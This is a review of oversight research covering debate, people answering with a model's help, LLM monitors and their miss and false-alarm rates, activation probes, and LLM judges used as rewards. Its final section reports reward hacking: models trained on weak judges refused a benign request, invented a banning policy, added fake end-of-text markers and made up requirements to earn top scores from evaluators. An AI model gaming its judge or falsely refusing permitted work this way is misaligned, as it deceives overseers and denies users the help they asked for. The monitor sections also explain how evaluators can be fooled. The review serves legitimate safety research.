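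Mathematics is also an awkward test for a critic. In pilot debates, Qwen sometimes reached the right final number through an unjustified step. A critic who validly objected to that step would have been marked wrong, because the answer key covered only the number.

Debate had done much worse in the coding experiments that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026. Two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own solution, and the judge accepted 90% of the wrong solutions after debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the solutions. The later paper attributes this to ambiguous specifications and faulty tests in the benchmark; a review found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. The debate format may also have contributed. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right in 11% of debates but 62% of consultancies, apparently because two confident debaters made it assume that one of them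 must be correct.

### Capability and training

The three pairings that gained on code and puzzles were also the most capable of the five. No pairing worked on both kinds of task, so the effects of task and model are also mixed. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that a critic's lead and a judge's tendency to check are themselves capabilities, and that their data can't cleanly separate them from general ability. Replacing the judge while keeping the debates the same comes closest to separating them, but they report that test for only one pairing.

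Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, used the judge's scores to select among many solutions instead of training models on the verdicts, which would have taken more compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker open model acted as the judge and estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated how often the highest-scoring solutions were correct. They used 28 questions from a coding benchmark, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in Lean.

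On the coding questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone favoured ones that looked better but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critiques that most lowered the judge's score made almost no further difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from an ordinary prompted critic. Rebuttals raised accuracy on code and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, which partly conflicts with the null result for single verdicts.

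The researchers also gave the proposer enough extra thinking tokens to match the longest debates. Debate still did better on code and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs. Their main judge gave its score in a single token, so it could not write out a check. A critic can therefore help select better answers even when the judge does none of the step-by-step checking that Elasky and colleagues consider necessary.

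## People who answer with a model's help

The simplest way for a person to get help from a stronger model is to talk to it. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants could freely question a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant before choosing one of four answers. With its help they scored 75.4% on the MMLU exam questions and 76.8% on the timed QuALITY reading test, about 10 points above the model's best results alone and further above their own unaided scores. A confidence-weighted vote among four assisted people raised accuracy to 78.0% on MMLU and 86.0% on QuALITY.

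People who only copied the model's answers would have scored no higher than the model, so the participants must have added something. Bowman and colleagues point to how participants questioned the model. On MMLU, participants asked for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer. They also asked whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation between questions, to check whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY, they asked for quotes and looked them up in the story.

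The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants for each question set. The researchers excluded one participant from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% unaided, and sandwiching requires people who need the model's help. The remaining participants saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer would not, although their accuracy barely improved. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

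### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages on questions they got right and 5.60 on questions they got wrong (p = 0.013). Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the model at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, with 3.61 messages for correct answers and 5.80 for incorrect ones.

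The pattern fits people answering when they know the answer and otherwise deferring to the model, which takes no skill at questioning. If careful questioning had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to do better.

Suppose a person takes a test of 100 four-choice questions, knows the answers to 40 and guesses the other 60. Guessing gets 15 of those right, for a total of 55. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, so it scores 60. If the person answers the 40 known questions and copies the model on the rest, the score is 40 + 36 = 76.

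That beats both of them by a wide margin, even though the person accepted all 24 wrong answers the model gave to the unfamiliar questions. The person only needed to know which questions to answer without help.

If the person knows a share k of the answers and the model's accuracy is m on both kinds of question, then

accuracy with the rule = k + (1 − k)m

gain over the model alone = k(1 − m)

The gain is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong, and it shrinks as the model improves. The person in this table always knows 40 of the answers.

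| Model alone | Person alone | Person using the rule | Gain over person alone | Gain over model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 76% | 21 points | 16 points |
| 75% | 55% | 85% | 30 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 55% | 94% | 39 points | 4 points |
| 99% | 55% | 99.4% | 44.4 points | 0.4 points |

A study that only compared people with and without the model would show the model's help becoming more valuable down the table, even as the person's own contribution almost disappeared. The rule also doesn't protect against a model that answers dishonestly when the person doesn't know the answer.

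If people guess at random when they don't know, an unaided MMLU score of 57.2% means they know about 43% of the answers. With a model that is right 57.2% of the time, the formula gives a score of 75.6%, and participants scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and participants may have got better answers out of it than the plain prompt did. Still, the formula could account for the whole MMLU gain.

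The transcripts don't prove that participants followed the rule, though. People probably talk longer about harder questions, and a long conversation that ended in a wrong answer may still have given them a better chance of being right than deferring at once. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the rule probably contributed.

On QuALITY, the number of messages was nearly the same for right and wrong answers (4.53 and 4.54). The rule would have been hard to use there, because participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words and couldn't read enough to know the answer. Checking the model's quotes against the story also tested its claims, much as verified quotes do in debates about hidden texts. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence that people can add something beyond their own knowledge.

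### Questions that participants could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions too specialised for most participants. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on 75% of them. Participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

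In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both answers.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and talking to the model | 73% |
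| Model alone | 75% |

Talking to the model helped, but participants who hadn't seen the arguments still did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003). Those who had seen them did about as well as the model, though the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. A score of 55% with two options means that people knew only about 10% of the answers, so even perfect use of the rule would have put them just 2.5 points above the model. Because participants had so little knowledge to add, the advantage that Bowman and colleagues had found disappeared. The studies also used different models, questions and participants, so the result supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

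Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions right, or 37.5%, worse than a coin toss. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 had given the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. Overall accuracy was 71%, so participants must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers.

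Reading both arguments did help on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), with no clear loss on the others. This analysis was unplanned and rests on one answer from each participant. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar benefit with model judges in open debate, but those judges also rejected more correct answers.

The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check facts. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of points GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

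Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74% (p = 0.19), so the guidance did not help. On questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of participants, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer and let people stop early or carry on past 20 minutes.

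Research also made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several participants said they believed the answer because they had found nothing to contradict it. In an unfamiliar subject, failing to find an error in 20 minutes is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Ten other people answered the questions using web searches alone and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers. The group was small and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but its average suggests that web research was about as accurate as GPT-4. People who had both web search and GPT-4's answers did no better than people who had only one. If the two sources contained different mistakes, participants failed to use one to correct the other.

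Recchia and colleagues caution that their results say little about stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds, or about expert judges.

### Teams compared with the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) shows a similar pattern in people working with AI. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations.

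| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The average team did better than people alone but worse than whichever partner was better. Teams gained when people were the stronger partner and lost when the AI was. They also lost on tasks that required choosing between fixed options (−0.27), and gained on creative tasks (+0.19), though that gain was not statistically significant.

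Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In an experiment with the same design that used bird photographs, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the team 90%. On the hotel reviews, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. They apparently overruled it on reviews they wrongly thought they could judge, so the deference rule can fail when people misjudge their own knowledge.

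Most of these experiments involved older AI systems that gave a recommendation and left the final decision to a person. Recchia and colleagues note that there is no overall effect when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. Always choosing the correct answer when the two differed would have added 8.9 percentage points to the model's accuracy of 68.9%. The best method they tried, which chose between the two answers by confidence, added 0.4 points.

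*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller overlap and a larger opportunity. Committees of three people were right and a Claude Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items, which included unsafe agent plans and deceptive conversations. The researchers had selected tasks that were difficult for models, so we can't tell from this figure whether the opportunity is shrinking as models improve.

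People seemed to make up for fewer of Sonnet's mistakes when they saw its suggestions. When they chose after reading up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on items that it got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues treat this as an observed difference between conditions, not as proof that the suggestions caused it.

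The best evidence that people can do more than defer to a model comes from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026). They analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, people scored 55.5%, GPT-4o 71% and Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, they estimated that working with GPT-4o added 24 points to people's accuracy and Llama added 16.

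Some of this could still come from the deference rule, because Riedl and Weidmann count good decisions about whose answer to use as part of the benefit of teamwork. But people also improved on questions the model could not solve alone, where copying its usual answer would not have helped. By contrast, the same analysis of an older experiment, in which people read fixed advice from an AI and could not reply, found that people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong.

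People may therefore get a correct answer through conversation that a direct question misses, as happened in 20 of the conversations with GPT-3.5. The person would then be contributing to the result, but only if the model can reach the answer and will give it.

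## LLM monitors: model strength, prompt, information and procedure

People can't read everything that deployed models write, so developers often use another model as a monitor. The monitor usually receives a task and a record of what the target model did, sometimes with its reasoning, and returns a verdict or a score.

A stronger underlying model can help a monitor catch more misbehaviour. It may also raise alarms more or less readily than the model it replaces, and it can't detect anything that its input doesn't reveal. Comparisons of monitors often mix these effects.

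### Misses and false alarms

Two error rates describe a monitor that gives yes-or-no verdicts:

miss rate = misbehaving cases not flagged / all misbehaving cases

false-alarm rate = benign cases flagged / all benign cases

A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of 0, and one that flags nothing has a false-alarm rate of 0, so either rate alone can make a useless monitor look perfect. One way to combine them is

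balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

which gives 50% to both of these monitors and to one that flags cases at random.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors on 3,010 responses, grouped in pairs of one benign and one misbehaving response. The misbehaviour ranges from openly harmful answers to specification gaming, where a model satisfies the evaluation without doing the task properly.

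Across the 22 models, the rates of misses and false alarms had a correlation of −0.54. If the models had differed only in ability, the better ones would have made fewer errors of both kinds and the correlation would have been positive. The negative correlation suggests that they also differed a lot in how readily they raised an alarm. Switching the monitor's underlying model can therefore reduce misses without making the monitor any better at telling good behaviour from bad.

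The models also differed in ability. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and many models had higher miss and false-alarm rates than another model, which a different threshold can't explain. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast had some of the best combinations of the two rates. Size didn't reliably predict ability, since the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1 both raised many false alarms. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B missed far fewer cases than the ordinary version.

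### Other prompts and training for the same backbone

Yang and colleagues also gave four of the models three prompts. They asked only for a verdict in the first, required quotes as evidence in the second, and included a few labelled examples in the third. Each cell below gives the miss rate and false-alarm rate, with the resulting balanced accuracy in brackets.

| Backbone | Verdict only | Quoted evidence | Labelled examples |
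|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% (66.0%) | 25% / 50% (62.5%) | 18% / 48% (67.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% (71.0%) | 13% / 53% (67.0%) | 22% / 35% (71.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% (74.5%) | 7% / 58% (67.5%) | 11% / 46% (71.5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% (65.5%) | 20% / 36% (72.0%) | 30% / 29% (70.5%) |

Asking for evidence reduced misses for all four models, but for three of them it raised false alarms enough to lower balanced accuracy. The researchers conclude that prompting mostly trades one error for the other, although the evidence prompt reduced both errors for Qwen3-14B. The prompt also changed which backbone looked best. Gemini led Qwen by 9 points when the monitors gave only a verdict and trailed it by 4.5 when they had to quote evidence.

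When misbehaviour is rare, the evidence prompt adds many false alarms for each extra case it catches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour and Gemini's error rates are the same as on the benchmark. With the verdict-only prompt, Gemini would catch 85 of them and raise 3,564 false alarms. With the evidence prompt, it would catch 93 and raise 5,742, or about 270 more false alarms for each of the eight extra catches. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since many of the benchmark's benign responses answer requests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving.

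Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one type of misbehaviour and tested it on others. These are its results for specification gaming in code:

| Training data | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% | 55% |
| Insecure code | 90% | 1% | 55% |
| Sycophantic answers | 15% | 79% | 53% |

All three versions of the monitor were only slightly better than chance at this task, although someone who looked only at the miss rate would conclude that training on sycophantic answers had made it much better and that training on insecure code had ruined it. Training did help with the fault it covered. Balanced accuracy on insecure code rose from about 73% to 98% after training on that category.

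### Severity scores from 16 models

Many monitors return a score instead of a verdict, and someone then decides which scores trigger a review. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models that rated 2,904 coding-agent trajectories for severity on a scale of 1 to 10. A model created the trajectories by inserting failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. The monitors were told which type of failure to grade, but not what had been inserted or where.

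The main measure was the Spearman correlation between a monitor's ranking of the trajectories and a reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. With extended thinking off, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.89, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored between 0.67 and 0.72. All the monitors had the same rubrics and trajectories, so the difference came from the models.

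Extended thinking added 0.06 to 0.09 for small models, which closed part of this gap, but it made almost no difference for the strongest models (0.012 for Opus 4.8). The required output may explain this. Every monitor had to write a structured rationale and usually gave its score 60% to 80% of the way through, so it did some reasoning before scoring even with extended thinking off.

The models also used the scale differently. Apollo Research describes an agent that ran a full production pipeline when its task was only to fix a bug and write tests (reference score 8). Another agent committed a website token that is public by design (reference score 2). The last column shows which alarm thresholds would flag the first case and pass the second.

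| Monitor | Production run | Public token | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | None |

A developer who set the threshold at 7 for GPT-5.4 and then switched to Opus 4.8 would miss the production run, although Opus separates the two cases just as well. A new threshold would fix that, but it wouldn't help with GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, which gave both cases the same score. The two cases illustrate disagreement and are not typical. GPT-5.5 was one of the best monitors overall.

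Apollo Research also checked whether averaging several scores helps only because it uses more computation. Averaging one call each to two different models nearly always beat averaging two calls to the same model. Averaging repeated calls cancels random variation but keeps the model's tendency to score high or low, while different models' tendencies partly offset each other. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.90 for Opus alone. Even this small gain may be overstated, because the researchers chose the pair and measured its performance on the same data.

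The reference scores are a bigger concern because a pipeline of several LLMs produced them. These LLMs were told which failure had been inserted, and the pipeline matched the researchers' own judgement in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand, but a monitor could still do well by sharing the pipeline's scoring tendencies. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other at 0.93, more closely than any monitor agreed with the reference. Some of the strong models' lead could therefore reflect a shared way of rating severity, although a gap of almost 0.2 is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

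### One recipe on three backbones

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to monitor other models' reasoning. The monitor receives the task, the reasoning and a description of the behaviour to look for. The description can be specific, such as whether a user's claim pushed the model towards answer B, or broad, such as whether the model was sycophantic.

Yan and colleagues used the same data and nearly the same training procedure on three backbones. They scored each monitor with

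100 × (1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

which is 0 for a monitor that always or never raises an alarm and 25 for one that flips a coin. The table gives averages over 11 categories of behaviour, next to the best prompted model and the best guard model. Guard models are classifiers that developers build to enforce safety policies.

| Monitor | Specific descriptions | Broad descriptions |
|---|---|---|
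| OwlSight on Llama 3.2 3B | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| OwlSight on Qwen3.5 4B | 69.6 | 66.8 |
| OwlSight on Qwen3.5 9B | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, prompted | 68.3 | 55.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 48.8 | 40.8 |

Replacing OwlSight's 4B Qwen model with the 9B version raised its score by 2.9 points with specific descriptions and did not change it with broad ones. Replacing the 4B Qwen model with the 3B Llama model lowered the score by 7.1 and 4.9 points, respectively. Some of OwlSight's lead over the best guard model therefore came from the Qwen backbone, but the Llama version kept about two-thirds of the lead with specific descriptions and four-fifths with broad ones. The guard model has 20 billion parameters, so OwlSight's lead did not come from using a larger model.

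OwlSight often had more information than the guard models. It read the whole reasoning trace, while they read at most 16,000 characters. Qwen3Guard, another guard model, used its fixed safety categories and never received the description of the target behaviour. The comparison shows which monitor worked better under these conditions, but not how much of the difference came from OwlSight's training.

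The prompted models received the same information as OwlSight, which makes their comparison fairer. With specific descriptions, OwlSight's small lead over Qwen3.8-Flash depended on the backbone, since the Llama version scored 5.8 points lower than Flash. With broad descriptions, all three OwlSight versions beat Flash by more than 6 points.

However, Yan and colleagues chose OwlSight's threshold using validation data from the same 11 categories, while the prompted models just returned a label, so some of the lead could come from that calibration. Their main comparisons also leave out the untrained Qwen and Llama backbones, so it's unclear how much the training added.

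The backbones rank very differently across categories, which the averages don't show. The Llama version was the smallest of the three but did best on deception, reward hacking and sabotage, with both specific and broad descriptions. On jailbreaks with specific descriptions, it scored 54.7, compared with about 93 for the two Qwen versions. A developer concerned mainly with sabotage would therefore choose a different backbone from one concerned mainly with jailbreaks.

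### A monitor that supplies feedback

*AutoRAS* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) designs teams of AI agents to work reliably under attack. A monitor reads a log of each team's work and checks for nine failures, such as lost context or repeated steps, and its verdicts guide the design of later teams.

The researchers labelled 100 logs by hand, giving 900 yes-or-no judgements, and tested four backbones against them. GPT-4o-mini scored 94.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 96.2%, GPT-5.4 96.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 96.6%. The backbone seems to matter little here, although these scores mean that GPT-4o-mini made 46 errors and Gemini 3 Pro made 31.

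Monitors with these scores could still have missed many failures. If the correct answer was "failure" in 99 of the 900 judgements, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 89%. A monitor with 46 errors could have missed nearly half of the failures, and one with 31 could have missed nearly a third. Yue and colleagues do not break the errors down into misses and false alarms.

They tested how much the system depended on an accurate monitor by replacing it with one that flagged each failure at random 11% of the time. On exam questions from MMLU, accuracy under attack fell from 82.4% to 79.7%, still above the 76.5% of the best competing system. On mathematics problems, it fell from 54.9% to 53.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best competitor. The system therefore kept more than half of its lead in each test without a working monitor.

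Yue and colleagues also tried four other monitoring procedures on MMLU, and three did no better than the random monitor. One of these three read the whole log in a single pass and scored 75.2% under attack. Poor feedback might be worse than random feedback, or the difference might be chance, since the percentages suggest a test of only about 153 questions, where 2 points is three questions. Either way, the result is weak evidence that a monitor's backbone model doesn't matter in general, because this system didn't depend much on its monitor.

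### Probes on the target model's activations

A monitor doesn't have to be a second language model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the target model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If z is the average of these activations over a prompt, a linear probe calculates

s = w₀ + w · z

and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful as σ(s). Training sets the weights w₀ and w using labelled prompts. The target model computes z anyway, so the probe costs very little compared with running another LLM on every request.

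*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) added products of activations to a linear probe so that it could respond to combinations of them. To save computation, the probe can calculate these extra terms only when the simpler version's prediction is uncertain. On some target models, the terms raised accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompts. The target model and its activations stayed the same, so the gain came from the probe.

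The main comparisons are between types of probe, so this gain is not evidence that probes beat LLM monitors. Probes also make a monitor's strength harder to define, because a probe has no backbone of its own and relies on what the target model has already computed. That can include information that never appears in the target model's output, which a text monitor would lack even if it were far more capable.

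### What one transcript can reveal

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied a failure that can be impossible to detect from a single transcript. Several customers share an AI service, and when one asks for a personal detail, such as their delivery address, a fault may cause the service to return someone else's. If the wrong address is as plausible as the right one, a monitor can't tell from the transcript which one the service returned.

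Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts when the service works correctly, and P₁ the distribution when it leaks. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If A is the set of transcripts that a monitor approves, then

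balanced accuracy = ½P₀(A) + ½(1 − P₁(A)) = ½ + ½(P₀(A) − P₁(A)) ≤ ½ + ½TV

The last step follows because P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most TV. The bound applies to every monitor that reads one transcript, however capable the monitor is.

To vary TV, Xu made a share λ of the leaks obvious by using the wrong type of information, such as a blood group where an address should be. This makes TV equal to λ. When λ is 0.4, the best monitor blocks the obvious mismatches and approves everything else. It catches 40% of leaks and raises no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is 70%, which equals ½ + ½ × 0.4.

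Xu tested nine models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At a TV of 0, the models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a TV of 1, where every leak was an obvious mismatch, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Stronger models didn't do noticeably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

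When Xu added an instruction telling seven of the models to check whether the value was the right type for the requested field, their average score at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. At a TV of 0, they stayed at chance, as the bound requires.

Xu concludes that most of the shortfall was not a lack of capability. That holds for these models with this prompt, but the original prompt asked only whether the session was "safe to release", and the models had just 40 tokens for their verdict. A current reasoning model with enough tokens to reason might come up with the type check on its own. Part of the improvement therefore comes from how vague the first prompt was.

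A monitor may also lack the knowledge to use the evidence it is given. In another test, the leaks showed one particular value of the right type, and the models were given no information about which value that was. TV was again 1, so a monitor that knew the value could have scored 100%, but the models scored 49.8%.

### A second run and a rule for comparing

A monitor can overcome the single-transcript limit if it sees two runs of the same request, with the other customer's data changed between them. If the answer changes, the service must be using data that it shouldn't. Xu tested this second run with and without an explicit rule that the monitor should block if the two values differ and approve if they match.

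| What the monitor sees | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, comparing with an imagined second run |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the correct stored value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The rule did not help with one run but added 24.2 points with two. The second run added 15.3 points without the rule and 39.6 points with it, the latter measured against an imagined run. The effect of each change depended on the other, which a factorial analysis would report as an interaction. Every cell in the top two rows used the same models, so a stronger backbone can't explain the gain.

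The models failed when they had to imagine the second run, because they had no way to know what it would contain. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four possible values. In 62% of cases they repeated the value they had already seen, and then nearly always approved the transcript. When they invented a different value, they followed the rule and blocked the transcript only 15% of the time. When they could answer that they were unable to verify the transcript, they did so in only 12.6% of cases.

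Even real runs can miss a leak by coincidence. In a separate test with randomly reworded replies, each run could leak one of four values, so two runs showed the same one a quarter of the time. An ideal monitor would therefore catch 75% of leaks with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. With k runs and n possible values, the formula is

balanced accuracy = ½[(1 − n^(1−k)) + 1]

which gives 99.2% for four runs. The models scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four when the rule told them to compare only the requested value.

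When a leak could also appear in a detail mentioned in passing, that narrow rule caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested field but only 1.4% of those in the passing detail, and falsely flagged 0.9% of clean sessions. A broader rule, which blocked if anything differed, caught 90.4% of the leaks in the passing detail but flagged 75.7% of clean sessions. A second run gives the monitor more information, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

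LLM judges also missed a flaw in the benchmark itself. In an early version, Xu wrote the values by hand, and two strong models approved all 40 test fields as impossible to judge from one transcript. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Models given the correct stored value had appeared to reach 90% without a rule, but their score fell to 68.2% once Xu removed this pattern.

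The main result also held on transcripts from a real software fault in a production server. Balanced accuracy was about 51% with one run and between 91% and 93% with two runs and the rule, depending on how Xu produced the second run.

The choice of underlying model began to matter once the monitor had the right evidence and instructions. With two runs and the rule, models scored from 70% to 100%. When Xu lengthened the transcripts from 2 turns to 64, five of seven models held steady or improved, but Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B lost up to 39 points.

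Results also varied when Xu adapted the test to sycophancy. The second run repeated the question with the user expressing the opposite opinion, and a sycophantic model would change its answer to match. With one run, every model again scored about 50%. With two runs and the rule, the average rose to 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini, which had scored above 90% on leaks, stayed at 50%. The rule lowered GPT-4o's score from 99% to 89%.

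Monitors often overlooked sycophancy in AutoMonitor-Bench, and missing evidence may also explain some of these misses. Yang and colleagues identified sycophantic answers by running the same model with and without a misleading hint, but the monitors saw only one of those runs. They could still have caught many cases by solving the problem themselves, since every sycophantic answer was wrong. A stronger monitor model would help with that, while access to both runs would let the monitor see directly whether the hint had changed the answer.

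## Judges that supply the reward or the score

An LLM judge usually rates whole answers, while a monitor looks for particular kinds of misbehaviour. Developers use the judge's ratings as rewards in training and as scores when they report how well the training worked. When the ratings are wrong, a model in training can learn to produce the answers its judge overrates, and a useless method can look effective in the final scores.

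### Training on a judge's scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges of different sizes, with and without written reasoning, as sources of reward. Their "gold-standard" judge, the open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores.

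The non-reasoning judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Both kinds of judge then supplied rewards for training the target models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The gold judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

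| Judge that supplied the reward | Gold judge's scores as training went on |
|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 1.7B to 14B | Rose at first, then fell sharply |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | Fell too, but less severely and from a higher peak |
| Reasoning, 4B and 8B | Kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps |

Nearly all the target models ended up with close to the maximum score from their own judge, so the training reward didn't reveal the falls. Larger non-reasoning judges generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it. Penalising the target model for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent it either.

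Models trained with the larger reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge for terrible answers. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused. It claimed that platform policy forbade writing text, added a marker to suggest that its answer had ended, praised its own refusal and made up a policy banning the request. Liu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected.

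The gold judge gave this refusal a 9. Its instructions already included checking for answers written to manipulate the score, and adding instructions about this trick made no difference.

The gain also held under a different evaluator. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The same Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another Llama model, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

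The second Llama model also manipulated its evaluator. It added false end-of-text markers and made up extra requirements that its answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the made-up requirements as the user's. A second LLM evaluator is therefore a weak check on the first, because the same trick can fool both.

### Imitating the gold judge's reasoning

The successful reasoning judges had two advantages over the others. They reasoned before scoring, and they had learned how a much larger model reasons. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of these advantages by changing how they trained the judges. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means chance-level agreement.

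| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Target models' final scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating shorter traces | 86.0 | Mixed |

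The high scores required both written reasoning and a stronger model to learn it from. The 8B judge that had never imitated the gold judge's reasoning failed even though it wrote out its own, and rubrics from the gold judge were not enough either. Longer reasoning worked better. The traces averaged 982 tokens for the successful 8B judge and 200 for the one with mixed results.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers poorly predicted how well it would work in training. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but only training with the 4B judge produced models that the gold judge rated highly. Training pushes a model towards answers that exploit its judge, and the fixed answers had not been optimised in that way.

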